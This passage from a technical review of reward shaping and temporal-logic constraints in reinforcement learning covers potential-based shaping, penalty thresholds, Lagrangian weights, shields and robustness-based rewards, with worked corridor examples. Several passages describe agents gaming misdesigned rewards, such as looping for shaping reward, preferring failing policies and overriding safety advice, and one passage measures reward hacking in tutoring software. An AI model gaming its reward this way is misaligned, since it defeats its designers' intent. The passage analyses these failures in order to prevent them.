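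| What happens | Task reward | Shaping with Φ = −v | Shaping with Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Gets the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves on with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delivers the coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Steps on a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Steps on a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The choice of sign doesn't affect the optimal policy. With Φ = −v, every episode collects 0.9 in discounted shaping reward however it ends, and only delivering the coffee adds the task reward. But the immediate incentives look odd, because getting the coffee earns less than failing to get it, and stepping on a decoration, which ruins the task, earns 0.9 or 1. Camacho and colleagues note the reward for decorations and respond that the agent can't earn anything afterwards. The opposite sign, which is closer to what Ng and colleagues suggest,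 would immediately penalize stepping on a decoration.

### Potentials as starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps clarify how the sign affects learning. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other doesn't but starts with each entry of its Q-table higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

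The reason is a short calculation. If the first agent's table holds Q(s, a), the second agent's holds Q(s, a) + Φ(s), and its next update is proportional to

r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, we can move it outside the maximum. This leaves r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which the first agent also uses for its update. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). If the agents choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as most common methods do, they also behave identically.

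In the corridor, the potentials 0, 0.5 and 0 have the same effect as a Q-table that starts at 0.5 wherever the robot has coffee and at 0 elsewhere. The value of moving left in cell 1 rises above zero as soon as the robot first picks up coffee, well before the first delivery, so the robot starts learning earlier. Given enough experience, Q-learning reaches the same optimal values from any starting table, so the potential doesn't affect the best policy, and the formula behind it can't be used to explain that policy.

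However, starting Q-values strongly affect learning speed. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to reach a goal, starting the Q-values too low may make the time to find it exponential in the number of states and actions. If they start high enough and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. High starting values lead the agent to try new actions because the ones it has tried turn out worse than their starting values suggested.

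By this standard, Camacho and colleagues' potentials give the table pessimistic starting values, −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it. An action the robot has tried soon looks better than one it hasn't, even if it achieved nothing, and this discourages exploration. Their potentials nevertheless improved learning in both grid worlds. The equivalence doesn't explain this improvement. Something else in their set-up, perhaps replaying each step in every machine state, may have compensated for the pessimistic start.

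The invariance theorem thus guarantees only that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent may not learn that policy any faster, and a poor potential can slow learning. Bahrpeyma finds only partial theoretical results on when shaping helps. One is that learning can be much faster if shaping reduces the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward.

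Wiewiora proved the equivalence for values stored in a table but did not resolve the case of continuous states. With a neural network, a designer can't simply set the starting values, and an update for one state also changes the values of others.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Müller and Kudenko studied how the potential and the initial Q-values interact. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with the exact V* as its potential. Even with this ideal potential, it failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps when the Q-values started at 1 or −1. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable.

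The first update explains much of this. If all Q-values start at Q₀, an update raises an entry only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is 1, even the best actions lose value when tried, so the agent has to try everything, whereas when Q₀ is −1, even poor actions gain value and the agent keeps repeating them. The designer can correct for this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward of every step except those into a terminal state. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual task reward per step.

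By the theorem, this shift can't affect which policy is optimal. But it had a large effect on learning:

- *Grid world with a reward only at the goal.* Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values. In each case the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the recommended b.
- *Cart Pole*, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. The learner was DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. With b at zero or below, shaping made learning faster and led to a better policy. With b above zero, performance stayed close to zero.
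- *Mountain Car*, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to get out of a valley and loses 1 per step. DQN solved this reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with 1, which cancels the loss per step.

The shift can also reintroduce problems at the end of episodes. In a version of the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, the recommended b is about 1. With γ = 0.95, this lowers the non-terminal potentials by about 20, so the agent earns roughly 20 for any step into a state with potential zero, including states where the time limit cuts off the episode. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off. In theory, these runs would eventually have found the goal, but they did not find it within the training budget.

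Discounting also causes a problem when the potential changes little between states. At a potential of 0.5 with γ = 0.9, any improvement smaller than about 0.056 earns a negative shaping reward, because discounting takes away more than the improvement adds. The robot carrying coffee to the office, for instance, loses 0.05 on each step even though it is going the right way. Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially with progress, so that the size of improvement needed for a positive reward no longer depends on the current potential.

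### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials during training, for instance because the agent's value estimates have become better guides than the initial guess. In the corridor example, the robot's potential rises when it picks up the coffee, but the function that assigns potentials to product states stays fixed, so the original theorem applies.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that do change. If Φₜ is the potential function at step t, the shaping reward has to be

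F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The potential added on entering a state must match the potential subtracted on the next step, even if the designer revises the potential function in between. The terms in the sum then cancel as before, provided that the potentials stay bounded and are zero at terminal states.

Suppose the potential of "coffee" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 just as the robot picks up its coffee. If the program credits the old value on arrival and subtracts the new one on the next move, the robot keeps an extra 0.3, or 0.243 after discounting. This raises the return for walking from 0.590 to 0.833, so walking appears better than the gamble at 0.7. With the correct pairing, the program credits 0.5 on arrival, and the subtraction on the next move cancels it.

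The pairing is harder to maintain with a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which most deep Q-learning agents learn repeatedly. The rewards in the buffer contain old potentials. If the program leaves them alone, the learner combines steps from different periods, and their potentials no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating them. Suppose the potential of "coffee" has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 since the robot stored its steps:

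- The program may update only the potential of the state that the step enters. A step on which the robot just moves about with its coffee then earns 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 instead of −0.05. Pacing forever with the coffee appears to be worth 2.2, while the final step of a delivery earns only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the bicycle's loop again.
- The program may update both potentials. The same step then earns 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, and everything cancels.

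The second method is sound for any single version of the potential. However, every revision changes all the values the network is learning, and the theorem does not establish whether the network can adapt quickly enough. If the potentials depend on the agent's estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state, and Bahrpeyma warns that it does not carry over to the original task.

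### Adaptive rewards for temporal-logic tasks

Unlike the methods above, which try to preserve the optimal policy, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) deliberately change it in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*. They want an agent to complete as much as possible of a task given by an LTL formula, even if it can't complete the whole task. Potentials that are zero at the end of every episode are badly suited to this because they leave no lasting credit for partial progress.

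Their method works for co-safe formulas, which a finite sequence is enough to satisfy, such as "eventually coffee". It assigns each automaton state a distance from completion and rewards the agent for each transition by the amount that distance falls. The agent gets nothing for steps that make no progress, and it never loses reward it has already received. The reward therefore isn't potential-based, and it replaces the task reward rather than adding to it.

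Kwon and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The distances are 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both. With γ = 0.9, a policy that fails the task has a higher return than one that completes it. The failing policy gets the blue flag after 10 steps and then runs out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. The successful one gets the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue flag 4 steps later, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34.

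They also tried penalizing every step without progress, and the result was worse. The best candidate policy was now to go straight to the yellow flag, because this ended the episode and the penalties after 5 steps.

Kwon and colleagues solve this by changing the distances during training. After a set number of episodes, the program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is too low, the program adds a large number, such as 100, to the distance of every automaton state except those closer to completion than the agent's current policy gets. In the example, the distance with one flag rises from 1 to 101 while the distance with both stays at 0, so collecting the second flag now earns 101. The successful policy's return rises to 13.85, while the other's stays at 0.39. They prove that after some finite number of such updates, there is a policy that maximises the reward and makes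 the most progress possible. The theorem doesn't specify how much training this takes.

They compared the method with three reward-machine algorithms that used potential-based shaping: QRM, counterfactual experience and the hierarchical method with subtasks. The tests covered the office grid, a taxi grid, Water World and a simulated running robot, with ten runs per method. QRM could not be used on the running robot. Each environment also had a noisy version and a version in which part of the task was impossible, for example because the office was blocked.

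The adaptive rewards generally produced better policies in less time, and a higher completion rate on tasks that could be completed. The advantage was clearest in the impossible versions, where the other methods failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the potentials, under which completing a subgoal and hitting an obstacle are equally good endings. However, the tests scored one point per subgoal, which suits a method that rewards partial progress.

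In the noisy office, QRM and counterfactual experience did better than the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent chose the nearer coffee machine even though this made the route longer overall, a weakness shared by separately trained subtask policies.

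## Formulas as advice, as penalties and as hard limits

Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, even if that policy violates the formula used to define the potentials. This makes shaping suitable for a formula meant as a hint, but not for one meant as a safety rule. Using the same formula as a penalty or a hard limit may change which policy is best.

Suppose a cleaner mops cell 2 of the corridor while the robot is at the coffee machine. The rule is G ¬wet, "never cross a wet floor", and the six-move delivery now breaks it on the fourth move. The robot can take a side passage around the wet cell, but the delivery then takes ten moves, so the return falls from 0.590 to 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The table compares four ways of applying the rule.

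| Use of the formula | Best policy | Wet steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based advice | Wet route (0.590) | Yes |
| Fixed penalty for each wet step | Wet route if the penalty is below 0.279, dry route if it is above | Yes |
| Learned penalty weight, with a limit of zero wet steps | Dry route (0.387) | Yes, until the weight is high enough |
| Shield | Dry route (0.387) | None |

### How large a penalty has to be

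If each wet step costs p, the robot on the short route pays on its fourth move, where discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.9³ = 0.729. The route then returns 0.590 − 0.729p, so the dry route is better only if

p > (0.590 − 0.387) / 0.729 ≈ 0.279.

The designer can't normally know this threshold before training, because calculating it requires the returns of the best wet policy and the best dry one, which means solving the problem first. It also depends on the details of the task. With a detour of 20 moves it would be 0.625, and with a delivery reward of 10 instead of 1 it would be 2.79. With γ = 0.99, delay matters so little that a penalty of 0.039 is enough. Chance can have a larger effect than any of these. If the short route only passed close to the wet cell, and the robot slipped onto that cell on one trip in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 27.9.

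*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, under certain assumptions, that a finite threshold exists above which every optimal policy is safe and also solves the constrained problem. The threshold depends on the reward, the discount factor and the longest time an agent can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. A model from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) helps show why time matters. Unsafe states trap the agent and cost it C at every step from then on. An unsafe action may take up to H steps to lead there, and until then the agent can earn r_max per step. A safe action guarantees at least r_min per step forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that it is enough for C to exceed

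(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.11 if failure follows immediately, 1.87 if it takes 10 steps, and 193 if it takes 50.

For stochastic environments, *ROSARL* (2023) derives a strict bound on the penalty. Any penalty beyond this bound produces optimal policies that minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, while any weaker penalty does not. The bound depends on how long it takes to cross the environment and how much the agent controls where it ends up.

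Choosing a very large penalty to be safe creates other problems. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large coefficients can make the learner's updates noisier and its behaviour too cautious. In an experiment in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents collected data and then moved to set final locations. They needed an average of 105.8 steps with a large fixed penalty for failure, 27.8 with no penalty, and 18.1 with a penalty weight that the program adjusted during training. Each average covers 30 runs.

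### Restraining bolts

The person who sets a rule may not be the person who built the agent. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues studied this case in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018). Their restraining bolt, named after a device in Star Wars, is a separate program with its own sensors. It checks an LTLf formula over facts that the agent can't see, gives the agent extra reward when the formula holds, and sends it the current state of the formula's automaton. They state a theorem that the agent can learn the best policy for the combined reward from only its own observations and the automaton state.

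The proof assumes that the hidden facts don't affect what happens next once the agent's observations, the automaton state and the action are known. This assumption can fail, for example if the floor is wet only on some days and the robot can't see the water and discovers it only by stepping in it.

De Giacomo and colleagues tried bolts on three tasks:

- *Breakout*, a video game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot.
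- *Sapientino*, an educational game in which a small robot moves on a grid. The bolt required it to visit matching coloured cells, one colour after another.
- *A cocktail party*, where a robot serves the guests. The bolt required it to give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors.

De Giacomo and colleagues set training times, from three minutes to an hour, so that the agents always found policies that obeyed the formulas. These policies were not generally optimal.

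A bolt influences the agent only through reward, so the size of that reward matters here too. If a bolt adds b to the delivery reward for a dry delivery, the dry route returns 0.387 · (1 + b), which exceeds the wet route's return only if b is above 0.524. De Giacomo and colleagues do not specify how large the reward should be and claim only that the agent will conform "as much as possible".

### Learning the penalty weight

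In a Lagrangian method, the designer states how much violation is acceptable, and the program finds the penalty weight λ during training. After each round it applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − limit)),

where the cost is the expected discounted number of violations and η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

In the corridor, the wet route has a cost of 0.729. With a limit of zero and η = 0.1, each update adds 0.0729 to the weight. After four updates the weight is 0.292, which is above the threshold of 0.279, and the dry route becomes the best policy. This assumes that the robot relearns its best policy after each update. The designer never has to work out the threshold, but the robot keeps taking the wet route until the weight passes it.

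A limit above zero can also lead to a policy that no fixed penalty singles out. Suppose the designer sets the limit at half the wet route's cost. The best admissible policy then takes the wet route on half of its trips, for a return of 0.489. With a fixed penalty, the robot should always take the wet route if the penalty is below 0.279 and never take it if the penalty is above 0.279. At exactly 0.279, all mixtures are equally good.

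Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this point about deep learning in general. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. Minimising cos x + c · sin x instead, with a fixed weight c, gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which is needlessly strict. Their Lagrangian method found the solution at every limit they tried, but only when they damped the changes in the weight.

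They also give an example of tuning in which a search over fixed penalties needed seven full training runs to produce a neural network with at least half of its weights at zero, while a constrained method can do it in one. Their other objection is about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas everyone can see a change to a stated limit.

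The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear-cut. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained tutoring software that earns reward for keeping students engaged. Their method blocks any topic whose prerequisites the student has not mastered and learns weights for three other limits, including one on engagement without learning. In a simulation with 15 topics, it reduced an index of reward hacking from 69.9 to 44.5, while the engagement return fell only from 34.6 to 32.7.

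An agent with a fixed penalty had exactly the same results as one with no penalty. Olukola and Rahimi see this as a structural weakness of penalties. But in their 25-topic version, raising the penalty coefficient a hundredfold had no effect because the quantity it multiplied was almost zero at every step, so the experiment is a weak test of penalties. The learned weights didn't guarantee compliance either. In environments built from the records of two tutoring platforms, the method met all three limits in 20% of runs on one and in none on the other.

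### Shields

A shield acts before a violation happens. To build one, a program combines the formula's automaton with a model of the environment and starts with all the states in which the rule still holds. It removes any state where every available action might lead out of this set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the states that remain, the agent always has at least one safe action, and the shield blocks the unsafe ones. The model has to include every transition that can happen, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

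In the corridor, the shield blocks the step from cell 1 to the wet cell, so the robot learns the ten-move route without getting wet. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for any perfect filter, one that overrides an action only if it might leave the largest possible safe set. Such a filter makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. The best policy in the filtered environment is therefore the best safe policy, and any algorithm that would normally converge to an optimum can find it.

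Oh and colleagues conclude that safety need not reduce performance, but they compare against the best *safe* policy. The shield in the corridor still lowers the robot's performance by 0.203 compared with the wet route.

They tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to drive to a goal past pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly between walls. One filter simulated each move in advance to check that the car could still stop safely, and it had no violations in five runs per task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Both filters led to final returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. In one of the unfiltered methods, however, a crash ended the episode and all further reward, so the agent already had an incentive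 to drive safely.

Oh and colleagues object to limits on expected cost because they permit rare catastrophes. In the corridor, a limit of 0.00729 would allow one wet delivery in a hundred. A shield can also allow some risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within a given bound. It proves that the best shielded policy approaches the constrained optimum as the shield's risk estimates become exact, provided that some policy stays strictly below the bound.

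The shield should be in place during training. Olukola and Rahimi show why with an agent that can earn a reward of 1 by breaking the rule or 0.6 by keeping it. Trained without a filter, the agent broke the rule 99.9% of the time. When they added a filter after training, it blocked that choice but didn't steer the agent to the other one, and the return dropped to about zero. An agent trained under the rule earned 0.6. Similarly, a corridor robot that has learned only the short route might wait in front of the wet floor forever.

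Sometimes a designer needs the restriction only during training, for example because a robot's motor tends to fail if the robot turns right twice in a row. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives an exact condition for when the agent can still learn the policy that would be optimal without the restriction, provided the environment is deterministic and known. If a filter always blocks an action in a given state, the agent never learns that action's value. But a rule against two right turns in a row blocks the action only on some visits to the state, depending on how the agent got there, so the agent can try it on other visits. The learned policy may turn right twice in a row, so it is suitable only if the restriction no longer applies after training.

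### Offsetting the learning cost of a shield

A shield can make a task much harder to learn if the agent has to complete extra steps before it receives any reward. Planning for potential (P4P) addresses this by adding shaping to the shield. The designer describes a goal in logic, and a program counts the transitions from each state of the shield's model to that goal. States closer to the goal get a higher potential. The shield keeps the agent safe, while the potentials guide it towards the goal without changing which safe policy is best.

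One test used a simulated bank adviser that had to recommend a product and answer the customer's questions. It chose among 38 actions, with a reward of −1 per turn and +20 for giving the right information. The rules came from a real regulatory document. After 30,000 training dialogues, an agent with only a shield had a success rate of zero. P4P did about as well as an agent without a shield, but all the agents without shields broke the rules.

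### Advice compared with a shield

Like a shield, the shaping method of Jiang and colleagues starts from the set W of state-action pairs from which the agent can be certain never to violate the formula. All pairs in W get the same potential, and the others get less:

Φ(s, a) = C if (s, a) is in W, and d(s, a) < C otherwise.

For the cleaning robot that should keep a human in view, C is 1 and d is minus the distance to the nearest state in W. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, and with average reward there is no discounting, so the shaping reward is

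F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ for the task reward. As in the discounted case, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. Averaging over more and more steps makes these vanish, so the optimal policy's average reward stays the same. The theorem states that the values

Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

then satisfy a modified Bellman equation for the shaped reward. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

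This last step matters because the potential differs between actions. Suppose following the human is worth 1.2 and leaving is worth 1.0, with potentials of 1 and 0. The shaped values are 0.2 and 1.0, which wrongly favour leaving. Adding the potentials back restores the right order. If the learned values start at zero, the added potentials also act like starting values in a Q-table, so the agent follows the advice until experience outweighs it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the right values, since the agent doesn't know a* and must use its current estimate.

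The experiments compared this shaping method, a shield and a plain learner, with formulas that fitted the task and formulas that didn't.

| Task and advice | Advice fits the task | Advice doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning: always stay in the kitchen | Only the kitchen gets dirty. The shield did well at once and shaping soon caught up. | Parts of the corridor get dirty too. Shaping learned to clean them and the shield did not. |
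| Cleaning: always keep the human in view | Rubbish appears only where the human is. The shield did best. | The corridor also gets dirty. The shield kept following the human, while shaping coped with the bad advice. |
| Cart-pole: keep the cart within the range that earns reward | Both did far better than the plain learner, which failed in most trials. | The formula gives the range as ±2 instead of ±2.4. The shield did worse than shaping. |
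| 6-by-6 grid: move only down or right | The shield did best. | A wall blocks this route from some cells. The shield never reached the best average reward. |

The cleaning and grid results are averages over 100 runs. In the human-following task with good advice, neither the learner with shaping nor the plain learner reached the optimum, because both kept losing sight of the human when they explored.

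Advice "fits" in these experiments if following it brings the most task reward. By that measure shaping is clearly more robust, and Jiang and colleagues describe the actions their formulas discourage as "not recommended" rather than unsafe. But the learner is guided only by reward, so it overrides a correct rule that lowers the task reward just as it overrides a mistaken one. With G ¬wet as advice, the corridor robot eventually learns that the wet route returns 0.590 and takes it on every trip, even if the rule exists to stop people slipping on the water the robot spreads.

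### Rules that require something to happen

A shield can enforce a rule that something must never happen, but not a rule that something must eventually happen, because no single delay breaks the second kind of rule. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must satisfy a formula with certainty while earning as much discounted reward as possible. The formula can be any that an automaton for infinite sequences can track, including any LTL formula.

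A best policy always exists for a safety rule that some policy can satisfy, but there may be none for an "eventually" formula. In their example, the agent can repeat a two-step loop that gives a reward of 1 each time, or go to a goal where it receives no further reward. The formula requires it to reach the goal eventually. With γ = 0.9, the return is 4.161 for ten loops and 4.737 for endless looping. Another loop before going to the goal always increases the return, but looping forever violates the formula, so no best policy exists.

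They prove that an agent can still get as close to the upper limit as the designer likes. It follows the policy with the highest reward for a fixed number of steps, staying where the formula can still be satisfied with certainty, and then switches to a policy that satisfies it. If the environment is fully known, an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time.

For an unknown environment, Zeitler and colleagues turn the problem back into one with a penalty. In their experiments, the agent gets

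−r_max / ((1 − γ) · γ^T)

if it breaks a safety rule or hasn't met the requirement by the last step, T. It can never earn more than r_max / (1 − γ) in total, and dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of a late penalty. The designer needs only the maximum reward, the discount factor and the episode length. In the corridor with a limit of 20 steps, the penalty would be 82, nearly 300 times what the wet floor requires. Even this isn't enough to rule out rare failures, since a policy that fails in the last step of one episode in a thousand loses only 0.01 of its expected return. The penalty in their general proof therefore also depends on the smallest probabilities in the environment.

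They tested the method on three tasks in which aircraft follow a leader. The agents earned reward for using an experimental controller but also had to reach a target region without getting too close to the leader or an obstacle. In the fleet task, two aircraft had to keep returning to the region without colliding. The table shows the share of episodes that satisfied all the rules, with the share of the maximum reward in brackets.

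| Learner | One aircraft | With obstacles | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalties for safety only | 2% (78%) | 20% (94%) | 0% (99%) |
| PPO with the full penalties | 100% (53%) | 100% (89%) | 100% (59%) |
| SAC, another common algorithm, with the full penalties | 100% (49%) | 100% (93%) | 0% (100%) |
| CPO, which limits expected cost instead | 100% (41%) | 0% (24%) | 12% (23%) |

PPO with the full penalties was the only method that succeeded in every task. CPO was at a disadvantage because it trained for about 2 million steps, compared with about 8 million for the others. The figures are for the best policy from each method's training, tested from 100 random starting points. A policy that fails 3% of the time would succeed in all 100 runs about one time in twenty, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the agent satisfies the formula with probability 1.

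In another task, a satellite had to move to a new orbit using as little energy as possible. The best policies reached the orbit but used 57% more energy than the theoretical minimum, or 37% more when there was an obstacle to avoid. Zeitler and colleagues suspect that the penalty was so much larger than the deduction for using fuel that the agent had little incentive to save fuel.

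## Rewards from the degree to which a formula holds

A robot that carries the coffee to cell 3 and stops there violates F(coffee ∧ F office), and so does a robot that never moves. If the reward depends only on whether the formula is true, both get no reward, and the learner can't tell that one was a single step from success. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, trace the sparse rewards in much of this literature to such true-or-false semantics. A reward machine can give a separate reward for picking up the coffee, but it gives none for getting closer to it. Graded semantics assigns every sequence a number for how close it comes to satisfying the formula, or by what margin it satisfies it.

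### Measuring the margin

Robustness is the usual measure of the degree to which a formula holds. It is best known from signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals. STL operators can carry time bounds, such as F[0,5] for "within the next 5 seconds". The atomic facts are inequalities, and the robustness of an inequality is the margin by which it holds. In the corridor, let x be the robot's cell, and let "coffee" mean x < 0.5 and "office" mean x > 3.5. Their margins are 0.5 − x and x − 3.5.

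Taking minima and maxima of the margins then gives a margin for a whole formula. In the examples below, a robot is in cell 1 on its way to the coffee machine, and the rest of its delivery will take it through cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Formula | Robustness ρ at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) | ¬coffee: 0.5 |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) | coffee ∧ office: −2.5 |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) | coffee ∨ office: −0.5 |
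| G φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ ≥ t | G ¬office: −0.5 |
| F φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ ≥ t | F coffee: 0.5 |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over t′ ≥ t, of min[ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′] | ¬office U coffee: 0.5 |

If an operator has a time bound, the minimum or maximum is taken only over the steps within that bound. A sequence with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it.

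For the whole task, F(coffee ∧ F office), take the six-move delivery from cell 2. When the robot is at the coffee machine, the coffee margin is 0.5 and the best office margin still to come is also 0.5, so the smaller of the two is 0.5. At every other step the coffee margin is negative. The largest value over all steps, and so the robustness of the delivery, is 0.5. Other paths score lower:

| Cells visited | What the robot does | Robustness |
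|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Delivers the coffee | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | Stops one cell short of the office with the coffee | −0.5 |
| 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Turns back one cell short of the machine and goes to the office | −0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Gets the coffee and stops | −1.5 |
| 2 | Never moves | −1.5 |

### Where margins mislead

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas the robustness of an "always" formula is the smallest margin in the sequence. Suppose the formula is "x is always positive" and the reward at each step is the margin. A sequence with margins (3, 3, −1) totals 5 and one with margins (1, 1, 1) totals 3, so the agent prefers the sequence that violates the formula. Discounting with γ = 0.9 changes the totals to 4.89 and 2.71 but leaves the order unchanged. Giving the robustness of the whole sequence as a single reward at the end yields −1 and 1, which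 ranks the sequences correctly, but that reward is delayed and depends on the whole history.

A minimum also doesn't change when any part of the task except the worst improves. In the table, a robot that gets the coffee and stops scores no better than one that never moves. The coffee makes no difference to the score until the robot has carried it back as far as cell 3.

Another problem is that the choice of units affects which actions raise the score. If a car is 0.4 metres farther from a wall than the required minimum and 2 metres per second below its speed limit, the minimum of the two margins is 0.4, so the agent can raise its score only by moving away from the wall. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead, the margins become 40 and 2, and the agent can raise its score only by slowing down. The designer therefore has to scale the margins before comparing them.

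Most of the methods below use the degree to which a formula holds as the whole reward. Policy invariance doesn't apply to them, because they have no separate task reward whose optimal policy could be preserved. The relevant question is which policy is optimal under their own reward.

### Rewards for whole episodes

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used robustness to train robots with continuous states and actions. Their language, truncated LTL, applies to finite sequences of any length and makes time bounds optional. They argue that someone designing a robot to put a beer in the fridge shouldn't have to guess how many seconds it needs to open the door. The agent gets the robustness of the whole episode as a single reward at the end, which avoids the summing problem and makes the best policy the one with the highest expected robustness.

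Li and colleagues compared the robustness reward with two others on a simulated arm with three joints. The discrete reward gave 5 for reaching a goal and −2 for touching an obstacle, while the continuous reward used distances, with weights chosen by grid search. When the arm had to reach one goal and stay there, the continuous reward did about as well as robustness. When it had to visit three goals in order, robustness did much better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy. All the agents were scored by robustness, which favours those trained on it. However, a positive score does mean that the arm completed the task.

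A real robot also learned to put bread in a toaster from a reward of this kind. The formula required the gripper to stay closed until it reached the slot and to stay open afterwards. After 80 rounds of training with 10 attempts each, the robot succeeded in all 10 test trials, whereas with a hand-written reward it never learned when to release the bread.

Li and colleagues see the minimum as an advantage because it focuses learning on the part of the task with the smallest margin. They warn that learning can focus entirely on one part if its margin changes on a different scale from the others, and they had to scale the gripper's margins by hand.

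### Rewards for short windows

A single reward at the end credits every state in the episode equally, whether or not it contributed. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) avoids this by computing rewards over a short window. Its formulas begin with "always" or "eventually". The program drops that outer operator and rewards each step in the window with the robustness of the remaining formula, using no states past the window's end.

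This method has the same summing problem. If the program drops "always" from "x is always positive", the reward at each step is the margin of x, so (3, 3, −1) again earns more in total than (1, 1, 1). A policy that maximises this reward may violate the formula even when another policy could satisfy it. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh distinguish their method from potential-based shaping because it designs a new reward instead of adding to an existing one.

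They tested it on two tasks:

- *Cart-pole.* The standard reward lets the cart drift slowly. The formula required the agent to keep the pole within 2 degrees of upright and the cart near the centre, and to keep bringing the cart almost to rest. With window rewards, the agent balanced the pole for longer early in training. This test used a variant of robustness that replaces minima and maxima with products and sums.
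- *A simulated drone.* The formula required it to get within 5 centimetres of a goal in 5 seconds without rotating too fast. The window covered only half a second, so each reward reflected how close the drone would get in that time. The agent learned faster than one with a hand-tuned reward. However, the learning curves show normalised values of two different reward functions, so it is hard to tell which agent flew better.

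### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli avoid the problem with units by giving each atomic fact a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, and the other operators use minima and maxima as before. A program translates the formula into a monitor, which works like a reward machine but also has registers that store numbers. For "eventually at the office", a register stores the highest value of "at the office" so far. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight the designer chooses. If the agent breaks a safety formula, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less at each step for the rest of the episode, in place of the rewards from all other formulas.

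Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of the monitor's states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula. The monitor can be much smaller than an ordinary LTLf automaton because its registers hold the history. Its states advance in the same way whatever the agent does, so they contain no information about the agent's progress. In Adalat and Belardinelli's product MDP, the agent sees the monitor's state but not its registers, so two situations that look identical to the agent can bring different rewards.

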